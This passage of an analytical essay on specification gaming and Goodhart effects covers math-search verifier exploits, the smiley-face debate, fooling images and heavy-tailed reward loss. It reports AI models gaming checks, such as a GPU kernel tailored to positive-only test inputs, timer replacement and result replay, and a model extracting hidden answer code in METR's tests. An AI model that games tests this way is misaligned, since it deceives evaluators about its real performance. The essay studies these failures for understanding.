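Georgiev and colleagues name positivity as a constraint that leaks when a program checks it at separate points. Suppose a function must stay above zero between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

p(x) = (x − 0.55)² − 0.0001

passes, because its lowest tested value is 0.0024, at 0.5 and 0.6. It is negative between 0.54 and 0.56.

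*Interval arithmetic* closes this gap by calculating with whole ranges of numbers. When x ranges from 0.5 to 0.6, x − 0.55 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square lies between 0 and 0.0025, and p(x) lies between −0.0001 and 0.0024. This range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator does not certify the function. If the last term were +0.0001, the range would run from 0.0001 to 0.0026, which would prove that the function is positive throughout the interval. When a range is too wide to give an answer, the program splits the interval into smaller pieces and tries again. A limit on the slope also works, as it did in the triangle problem. If the slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the sample points are h apart, the function can fall by at most L·h/2 between a sample point and the midpoint to the next one.

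Search can also exploit rounding errors. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so subtracting two nearly equal numbers can give a result with the wrong sign. For a problem about where a certain function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast floating-point evaluator that could accept wrong answers, and a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions. Exact fractions alone can still miss a dip between sample points, because the value at 0.5 doesn't determine the value at 0.55. For polynomials, though, Sturm's theorem gives the number of roots in an entire interval, including any between sample points, in finitely many exact steps.

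A numerical tolerance is safe when there is a proof that any result within it can be corrected to an exact one. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's arrangements had tiny overlaps, but once the total overlap penalty was below about 10^-20, a simple mathematical argument proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. This raised the known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. For the problem of placing points evenly on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any error below 10^-8. They call these results candidates and leave rigorous certification to future work, which could use interval arithmetic software.

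In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends. The solid must stay inside the corridor at every moment, but a program can test only separate positions along the way. The mathematicians therefore made each movement very small and counted only the cells of the solid that provably stayed inside throughout. This rigorous method guaranteed a volume of 1.81, slightly less than their estimate of 1.84 for the true volume.

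These mathematicians caught exploits in the overlap and triangle problems because the scores were impossible. A milder exploit would have been harder to catch. In the overlap problem, a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a new record, since it lies between the best known example and the proven limit. An unexpected score can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about the roots of polynomials true. For degree 5, they expected the smallest value of one constant to be 0.6, but AlphaEvolve's search pointed to 0.543. They had overlooked the condition that the roots sum to zero, and another mathematician later proved the corrected inequality.

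### GPU code that returned its input

Programmers also use language models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). A typical benchmark gives the model a reference program, checks that the model's kernel produces the same output on some test inputs, and rewards speed.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) documents a kernel that passed such a check without computing anything. The task was ReLU, which replaces every negative number in a list with zero and leaves the others alone. The benchmark generated only positive test inputs, which ReLU doesn't change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that returns the input as it is if the input's format matches the known test configuration, and otherwise runs a genuine ReLU kernel. The measured speedup was 374-fold, the highest in the benchmark.

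For positive numbers, returning the input is correct. If the goal was "give the correct output on these inputs", the kernel truly meets it, and very efficiently. But the benchmark was meant to test ReLU, and if an input in the same format contained −3, the kernel would return −3 instead of 0. The fault is therefore in the checker, whose inputs covered only half of the operation's domain. *KernelBench-Verified* calls the exploit deliberate because the kernel's second branch would let it pass a check with inputs of other shapes. Whether or not a language model can have intentions, the branch is good evidence that the code was tailored to the test.

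That branch would also escape one proposed test. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) discusses kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer that worked on the benchmark's inputs but failed on other inputs they were supposed to handle. It proposes stating the full class of inputs for each kernel and testing shapes that the benchmark left out. The ReLU kernel would pass a test on those shapes because its genuine code handles them. Only an input with negative values in the benchmark's shape would expose it.

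Another GPU exploit depends on a detail further below the specification, the data left over in memory. A program can reserve a block of memory of a given size without setting its contents. If the reference program has just run, the block may still hold the right answer, and a kernel can then pass the check without writing every element of its output. The output is correct, but the kernel did not compute all of it, and the unwritten elements would be wrong if anything else had used that memory first. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so that the kernel cannot receive the same block.

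### How much depends on which successes count

In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

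METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model that it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

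| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

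The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 because the definition of completing a task differs between them. The two exploits above are closer to faults in the checker than to exotic realizations, since a programmer who copies the expected answer has not solved the problem. But someone who defined success as "the submission passes the tests" would have to put many such runs in the last row.

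### Why the cases do not give a rate

Nobody knows how many searches were run to produce these four exploits. The rate would be one in ten if there were 40 searches, or one in a million if there were 4 million. Experimenters are also more likely to write up an oscillator that turns out to be a radio than one that works as planned, which makes exploits look more common than they are.

Detection biases the record in the other direction, because subtle exploits are easier to miss. The triangle exploit was noticed because its score was better than the known optimum, and a 374-fold speedup for such a simple operation is large enough to raise suspicion. A kernel that skipped a tenth of its work and ran slightly faster might still be recorded as an ordinary success. It is unclear which bias is larger, so the published cases support neither a high nor a low estimate of how common such exploits are.

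The 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* come closer to a full record, because Georgiev and colleagues set out to report failures along with successes. Counting the exploits there still would not show how often they occur without intervention, because the mathematicians fixed exploitable scores as they found them and built precautions into later ones. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, for instance, they required the contacts to lie within a limited region, because the search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel.

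*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, gives a rate with a known denominator. Its automated checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, which implies about 4,060 submissions. These were the four most common exploits:

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of submissions | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% | Exotic realization, if the goal was a result within the allowed error |
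| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | Tampering with the measurement |
| Moving work to a part of the GPU that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% | Fault in the timing |
| Storing correct results during the check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Fault in the checker |

Only the first row plausibly contains unusual ways of meeting a stated goal. A kernel that computes at lower precision can still match the reference as closely as the check requires, so it meets the numerical condition even though the designers wanted full-precision arithmetic throughout. In the other three rows, the reported speed is false. This distinction is not always clear. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that return a result stored for a different input, which should fail the comparison but occasionally falls within the permitted error.

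The 14.5% figure applies only to one benchmark, the agents tested on it, and the exploits its checks could recognize. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. A rate for GPU kernels also can't be carried over to evolved circuits or heating controllers, where the search has different options and the score leaves out different details. Estimating how often a particular optimizer returns exotic realizations would require choosing its runs before seeing the results, examining the ordinary-looking ones as closely as the strange ones, and reporting the total number of runs.

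## Whether learned categories admit exotic realizations

People wrote the evaluators in the AlphaEvolve and GPU cases by hand, and each left out something its writers took for granted. A category learned from examples might do better. A program can learn from labelled photographs to find smiles in new ones, without anyone writing down rules for recognizing a smile. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a strong optimizer could still find exotic members of such a category, years before networks were good enough to test the question.

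### The dispute over smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed first training relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour led to it.

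Yudkowsky objected that the goal didn't require happy people. Hibbard (2003) quotes an early version of the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email replying to him that May. It lists two ways to satisfy the goal, "euphoride" (apparently an imagined bliss drug) and quintillions of tiny machined mannequins. Yudkowsky expected the machine to appear to work until it was physically able to replace humans. In a later book chapter, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, he replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. He asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human.

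The chapter also drew on an old story about the US Army. Yudkowsky never found an original source for it and calls it a parable that may not be fact. In the story, researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified all the photographs they had held back from training, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. The researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and their photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

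In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which only separates a machine's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. The army's network was bad at its task, whereas a machine that could fill the galaxy with smiley faces would have to be very capable.

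In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the difficulty applied generally to learning from labelled examples and rewards. A planet-sized network trained on the army's photographs would have failed in the same way.

### What the number of possible concepts proves

Yudkowsky set out the full argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides these images into members and non-members, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of them.

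For example, there are 16 possible images with four binary pixels, and therefore 2^16, or 65,536, concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the images, six remain unlabeled, and 2^6 = 64 concepts fit every label. Each of the six images belongs to exactly 32 of those concepts. A learner that gives all 64 equal weight therefore learns nothing about the six images from the ten labels.

This applies to ordinary new photographs as much as to molecular smiley faces, so the count alone can't explain why a learner would get one right and the other wrong. Real learners classify new photographs far better than chance because of their *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky accepts this and attributes the choice between concepts to how the machine performs induction, not to the data. His argument therefore also needs the premise that the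 machine's bias agrees with people's on ordinary photographs but differs from theirs on things nobody has photographed.

Yudkowsky expects a departure because people use their values to draw the boundaries of categories, often without noticing. Hibbard knows at once that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, because he knows he doesn't want his machine to make them. But someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky also mentions Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a legal dispute. A machine could not learn whether switching off her life support was murder from photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because labelling the photographs would not have required the relevant moral considerations.

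Sharper perception would not necessarily help either. A superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a human one and still include both in the category it had learned. This only partly answers Hibbard's reply about accuracy, because by "recognition" he meant drawing the boundary where people draw it. Yudkowsky shows that the examples don't guarantee such a boundary, but he does not show that a good learner would miss it. Whether it would depends on the biases of actual learners.

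### Fooling images

An image classifier gives a way to examine those biases. The microstates are images, the macrostates are the network's categories, and φ maps each image to the label the network gives it. The ordinary distribution is the distribution of photographs people take. If someone wants a picture of a lion and the network labels television static "lion", the network has made a measurement error. But in Hibbard's design the goal is the learned category itself, so the static satisfies the goal and is an exotic realization of it.

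The space of possible images is large enough to contain many that fool a network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^362,507 possible images. If only one in 10^1,000 of them fooled a network, more than 10^361,000 images would do so. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (Fort, 2024) makes the general point that things in high-dimensional spaces can be vanishingly rare and still very numerous.

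Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that networks would classify with high confidence. They used LeNet, which recognizes MNIST handwritten digits with a 0.94% error rate, and AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and gets 57% right on its first guess. An evolutionary algorithm kept the best image for each class, made random changes to it, and replaced it whenever a new image scored higher.

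In one version the algorithm changed pixels independently. In the other it evolved a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used this method to breed recognizable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped evolution would produce them too.

| Network | How the algorithm built images | Generations | Median confidence |
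|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | By formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | By formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognize most of the images. Even the weakest combination, building images pixel by pixel for ImageNet classes, produced images that AlexNet classified into 45 different classes with at least 99% confidence. Many of the images made by formula did contain some features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had helped raise it.

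They suspect that the cause is what a classifier learns to estimate, which is the probability of each class given an image and not the probability of the image itself. A toy case shows the difference. Suppose a single number x distinguishes two equally common classes, A and B, and x follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around 1 for class A and around −1 for class B. Then

P(A | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

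The classifier assigns a typical member of A, at x = 1, an 88% probability of belonging to A. At x = 10 that probability is more than 99.9999%, but only about one in 10^19 members of A lies that far out. Searching for inputs that the classifier labels A with the highest confidence therefore leads away from the real members of the class.

Retraining had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate class and repeated the search. On the digits, evolution still reached 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures to the fooling class, because people had bred them with the same kind of formula as the fooling images. It had learned to detect the formula's style, which is little protection against a search that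 builds images another way. Combining networks didn't solve the problem either. When the search used the average confidence of three networks with different designs, it still reached 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

These networks are very old, and their failures don't establish how a current one would behave. Larger networks seem to rely more on shape, as people do, and less on texture, but they are not immune to attack. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) cites earlier studies in which small, targeted pixel changes fooled CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, and in which attacks that transfer between models worked on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

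### Optimizing at several resolutions

The best contrary evidence comes from Fort and Whitaker themselves, who optimized images against CLIP and got recognizable pictures. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of 512 numbers, and the lists for an image and a caption point in similar directions when the two match. Adjusting an image's pixels directly to match a caption usually produces an almost perfect score and an image that looks like noise.

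Fort and Whitaker instead built each image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224 pixels:

I = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh(Σ resize(P_r)),

where P_r is the layer with r by r pixels, "resize" stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the result within the permitted range. The program adjusts all the layers at once. It also shifts the image at random, adds noise, and averages the scores of three CLIP models. After 100 steps, captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" had produced pictures of what they described, although nobody had trained the models to generate images.

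Their ablation adds the components one at a time and compares three images. Optimizing the pixels directly gives noise. Adding shifts, noise and several models gives some structure but not a coherent picture. Adding the layers as well gives a natural-looking image.

An image of two pixels illustrates the effect of the layers. Each pixel is the sum of a shared value and a value of its own. Let g_1 and g_2 be the rates at which the score rises as each pixel brightens, and let every value move in proportion to its effect on the score. The shared value then moves by g_1 + g_2 and the pixels' own values move by g_1 and g_2, so the first pixel changes by 2g_1 + g_2 and the second by g_1 + 2g_2. If the score rises equally when either pixel brightens (g_1 = g_2 = 1), each pixel changes by 3. If it rises with the contrast between them (g_1 = 1, g_2 = −1), they change by only 1 and −1. Without the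 shared value, both patterns would grow at the same rate. The layers therefore make large shapes grow faster than fine grain, and the difference increases with the number of pixels that a coarse layer covers.

The layers exclude almost nothing, because the finest one can still represent noise, but they favour ordinary-looking images among the many that CLIP scores alike. The random shifts, by contrast, change the goal. Fort and Whitaker move the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 positions. A pattern that fools the model in only one of these positions now scores about 1/12,769 of what it did before.

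A recognizer can apply a similar test by using reduced copies of an image. In a fine checkerboard of black and white, each block of four pixels averages to the same grey, so the pattern disappears from a half-size copy. A comment under *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* describes a classifier Fort and Lakshminarayanan built in 2024 that uses several reduced, noisy copies at once. Its robustness is disputed. Other researchers have attacked classifiers of this type, and Fort has replied that the attacks contained implementation errors and that successful ones often change the image in ways people can interpret.

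One kind of exotic realization, an image that spells out its caption, survives all these constraints. CLIP tends to score such an image highly because the word "volcano" in large letters also matches the caption, and the letters are visible at coarse resolutions and remain legible when shifted. Fort and Whitaker suppress lettering by penalizing similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", and they use a second penalty against several pictures stacked on top of one another. Remedies like these require someone to recognize the unwanted kind of solution and name it.

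The evidence is mostly sample pictures, without a measure of how often people recognize them. Quality varies between runs, and some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason. Still, the pictures suggest that a learned category contains more than noise outside the training data. CLIP's category for volcanoes includes realistic volcanoes, and a modest change to the search is enough to find them.

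### Training the recognizer against the search

One can also change the recognizer. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, reviews *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The aim is to find network settings θ that minimize the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the largest permitted change and L the size of the error.

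Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained networks in this way and then searched for image changes that would alter the networks' answers. They limited the changes to a size of 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The search had to make one animal look like another to change a network's answer.

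Davis uses this result to assess an exchange from 2018. Yudkowsky had predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles" in their categories that a powerful intelligence could find. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably remove them, given a large enough network and enough data. Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano and allows that squiggles may be fixable. But he grants Yudkowsky's side that a function that is right on almost all natural inputs isn't safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. He also notes that adversarially trained networks are still vulnerable to some attacks.

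A network can be highly accurate and still have such gaps, even on a very simple task. In an experiment that Davis describes, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million examples, the network made no errors in 10 million tests, yet its decision boundary crossed one sphere or the other along most axes.

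### Whether the agent would search for smiles at all

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, rejects a different step in the smiley-face argument. He doubts that a machine rewarded for human smiles would try to maximize whatever its recognizer classifies as a smile, because rewards reinforce the patterns of thought that preceded them. A machine whose rewards came from cheering people up might end up valuing that, and not molecular smiley faces, even if its recognizer would classify them as smiles.

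Pope adds that good values can't require perfect resistance to attack, because extreme pain or exhaustion could make any human act badly. He judges an agent's values by whether it steers towards or away from the inputs that would corrupt them. He doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, and he acknowledges that engineers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. But he argues that the smiley-face objection doesn't refute the scheme without further assumptions about how learning shapes an agent.

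That seems right for an agent that was only trained with the recognizer. It doesn't help with an agent that generates plans, scores them with the recognizer and carries out the best one, because that search optimizes for the learned category, however it was formed. Hibbard's phrase about hard-wiring learned values fits either design.

### From pixels to the physical world

In the image experiments, a program searches over pixels while the network stays fixed. An agent that optimized the physical world would have fewer options in one respect, because a program can set each pixel independently, while a physical object takes materials and energy to make and a camera blurs its finest details. Some fooling images may have no physical counterpart that would fool the network from several angles and in changing light.

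In another respect the agent would have many more options, because a picture records only part of the scene. Let cam(w) be the image that a camera takes of a physical situation w, and let f be the recognizer. If a happy person and a lifelike mannequin produce the same image, then cam(w_1) = cam(w_2), and so

f(cam(w_1)) = f(cam(w_2))

for every possible f. No improvement in image recognition can separate them. More sensors would, until the agent found something that satisfied those too. Experiments on single images also omit the reward for quantity. A network's confidence in one picture stops at 100%, whereas an agent that counts smiles gains from making them small and numerous, an instance of edge instantiation.

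Adversarial training is hard to apply here because it assumes that a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, and it needs a limit on what the attacker may change. A commenter under Davis's post points out that an AI optimizing the universe has no such limit, and that distance from a labelled example is a poor guide to whether a strange situation is good. Having people label strange situations directly would be slow, and their judgements may have squiggles of their own, as the altered animal pictures suggest.

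Yudkowsky's further point in *Magical Categories* holds even if the recognizer makes no errors. Suppose it accepts exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. Each face would belong to the category, yet Hibbard would be as horrified as anyone. Smiles are a good sign of happiness as long as happiness is what usually causes them, but here the wiring would cause them instead.

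In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepts that the column contained an error. He also recalls that he later restated the goal as the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds, which the machine would learn to recognize in humans. A face wired into a smile would not meet that goal. But the learned category would have to separate a satisfying life from a drugged one, and people who agree on whether a photograph shows a smile may disagree on whether a life is satisfying.

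## How the failure relates to Goodhart effects

The wired smiles fit a pattern that economists know from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It describes four kinds, and the split room has something in common with each but fits none exactly.

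### The four kinds

A *regressional* effect occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. A school that admits the applicants with the best exam results will get some who were merely lucky that day. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. But noise in a score affects the choice between options only when their scores differ, and every room with an average of 20 °C has the same U.

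An *extremal* effect occurs when selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is an insufficient model, such as a straight line that fits only the observed stretch of a curve. Another is a change of regime. For example, wind speed depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than within it.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest match. "20 °C means comfortable" is an insufficient model because it leaves out unevenness, which hardly varied in the rooms people knew. But the average in the split room is an ordinary 20 °C, and the extreme quantity is the 40-degree difference between the halves, which φ discards. An alarm that goes off when the average leaves the range from 18 to 22 °C would not go off here, even though keeping the proxy within its familiar range is a sensible precaution against extremal effects.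 The match is better when the goal is a count, because a builder who produces a thousand matchbox-sized rooms has pushed the macro variable itself to an extreme.

A *causal* effect occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which raises the metric without anyone learning more. The thermometer in a warm box is a case of this kind. The split room is less clearly one, because the average is a function of the temperatures in the two halves and not a separate effect of them, so there is no causal link to cut. Intervention isn't necessary either. Someone who surveyed a million existing rooms with an average of 20 °C and rented the one with the lowest heating bill might get a badly split room without touching a heater. (The cholesterol treatments fit better, since they replace the usual mix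 of causes.)

In an *adversarial* effect, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. According to a story that may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent finds a variable that was unobserved or constant in the situation the authorities first considered, and changes it. The temperature difference between the two halves of the room is such a variable. A contractor who gets a fixed fee for maintaining 20 °C and keeps the savings on fuel would fit the model well. But the controller has no rival goal, since its owners also want a low heating bill.

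### Proxy or definition

All four kinds of Goodhart effect require a proxy and something else that it stands for, as does the standard definition in Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. Whether the average temperature is a proxy depends on what the people who set the goal care about.

If the designers care about comfort, the controller's goal is a proxy for it. The goal tracks comfort in nearly all ordinary rooms, but optimization breaks that link, producing a Goodhart effect. The designers can then improve the proxy, for instance by adding a limit on unevenness, or restrict how the controller searches. Both remedies make sense because comfort (V) is a standard outside the goal that a better proxy would track more closely.

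But suppose a physicist wants the air in the room to store a certain amount of thermal energy. The average temperature then captures everything the physicist wants, and the split room is as good as the even one. U and V are the same function, so they cannot diverge. A better sensor would change nothing, and restricting the search would only add effort. If the physicist dislikes the split room after all, either the stated goal was incomplete, which brings back the first reading, or the physicist's wishes have changed and the remedy is to choose a new goal.

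An exotic realization counts as a failure only if it scores far lower on V than the ordinary ones do, so every clear failure of this kind falls under the proxy reading. The unclear cases are those where the people who set the goal never settled what they wanted, as with carbon-14 in diamonds. V is undefined there, so its correlation with U can't collapse, and they have to decide what the proxy should track before anyone can improve it.

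Even under the proxy reading, whether the failure counts as a Goodhart effect depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the four-way scheme never makes clear what phenomenon "Goodhart" refers to, and that any definition that includes regressional effects is very broad. The split room qualifies under a broad definition but not under one that requires an extreme proxy value. "Specification gaming" is a safer label because the definition in Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) doesn't require an earlier correlation between proxy and goal.

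### Goodhart's curse

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value is likely to have overestimated it. Suppose ten plans are each worth exactly 10, and an agent estimates each one with an unbiased, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 13.1, so the chosen plan will usually be worth less than its estimate. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Yudkowsky combined it with Goodhart's law and named the result *Goodhart's curse*, in which an agent that searches hard for high values of a proxy U tends to find places where U exceeds the true value V.

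Within a macrostate U is constant, so any such pull must come from the tie-breaker c.

It is not obvious when Goodhart's curse does serious damage. If a proxy U and the true value V follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, selecting for higher U keeps raising the expected V. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017) suggests that the trouble arises mostly when value depends on high-level features of a high-dimensional state. An optimizer can then adjust the state's many details to raise the estimates of those features, as a search for images that fool a classifier does with pixels. The bell-curve example has no such details to adjust.

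Goals over macrostates meet this condition almost by definition, since φ computes a high-level feature from a vast number of details. Mind adds that noise can play the same role as flexible details. If the feature people care about has an upper limit and the noise has none, then in a large enough set of data points, the ones that look most promising will be those with the most noise. These suggestions are informal and don't give the size of the loss.

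### A model of the loss

To estimate the loss, write the authors' value as

V(x) = U(φ(x)) + r(x),

where r averages zero within each macrostate under the ordinary distribution. The authors have then valued every macrostate correctly on average, and r(x) is whatever a particular realization adds or takes away. The optimizer draws N ordinary realizations of the desired macrostate and keeps the one with the highest c, which stands for cheapness on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

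If c and r are independent, knowing c gives no information about r. The chosen realization therefore has an expected r of zero, so the expected loss is zero no matter how many candidates the optimizer compares.

Now let c and r be jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5, and let r also have a variance of 1. Then

E[r | c] = −0.5·c,

so each standard deviation of cheapness costs half a unit of value. The cheapest of 1,000 candidates is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the cheapest of a million is 4.86 above it. The expected losses are therefore about 1.6 and 2.4.

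The loss grows slowly because the highest of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln N), a rate that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses for selection on a proxy. Doubling the loss therefore requires raising the number of candidates to roughly the fourth power. The optimizer produces a stuffy or draughty room of a kind people already know, because about one ordinary realization in 130 is at least 2.4 units below average.

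The negative correlation is an assumption, which is plausible when the things people value use up resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where raising any feature uses some. A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that this rules out improvements without trade-offs. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could sleep in their bed instead and be better off in every respect. Sealing a draughty window saves heat and makes the room more comfortable. If most improvements are like this, the correlation is positive, and at +0.5 the cheapest of 1,000 candidates gains 1.6.

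Selecting for c can cause large losses even when its correlation with r is near zero. Suppose one realization in a million is a split room worth −10, while all the others are worth 1, and the split room has a c of 6, which is higher than that of almost any ordinary candidate. The correlation between c and r is then only −0.006. Choosing the candidate with the highest c loses about 0.01 on average among 1,000 candidates, about 7 among a million, and about 11 among ten million, which is the full difference in value between the two kinds of room. This is a change of regime in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but it occurs along c while U stays the same.

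### Heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws have heavy tails and bell curves do not. In the model, a heavy tail turns the slow loss into a fast one. Let cheapness follow a power law, with a probability of t^-3 of exceeding t, and rescale it to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r be −0.5·c plus independent noise, so that its variance is still 1 and the correlation still −0.5. Only the tail has changed:

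| Candidates compared | Expected loss, bell curve | Expected loss, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 1 million | 2.4 | 77 |
| 1 billion | 3.0 | 780 |

With ten candidates, the two cases are almost indistinguishable.

Published results on heavy tails concern a slightly different situation, in which the optimizer selects on a proxy M = V + e, where e is an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers only outcomes for which M exceeds a threshold, and examines how their average V changes as the threshold rises. When V and e are independent, and e has a heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, the average V returns to what it was without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and e are independent but the tail of e is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows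 without limit.

The difference comes from how a large sum is most likely to arise. With two standard bell curves, 5 + 5 is about e^25 times as likely as 10 + 0, so a high M usually involves a high V. With two power laws whose densities fall as x^-4, starting at x = 1, 9 + 1 is about 60 times as likely as 5 + 5. One huge term accounts for most of the total, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

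Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalize it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the average reward can be arbitrarily high while the penalty is close to zero and the true value is no better than before. With the t^-3 tail from the earlier example, raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from 10^-9 to 1% adds about 15 to the average, at a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10^-18 to 0.001% also adds about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003.

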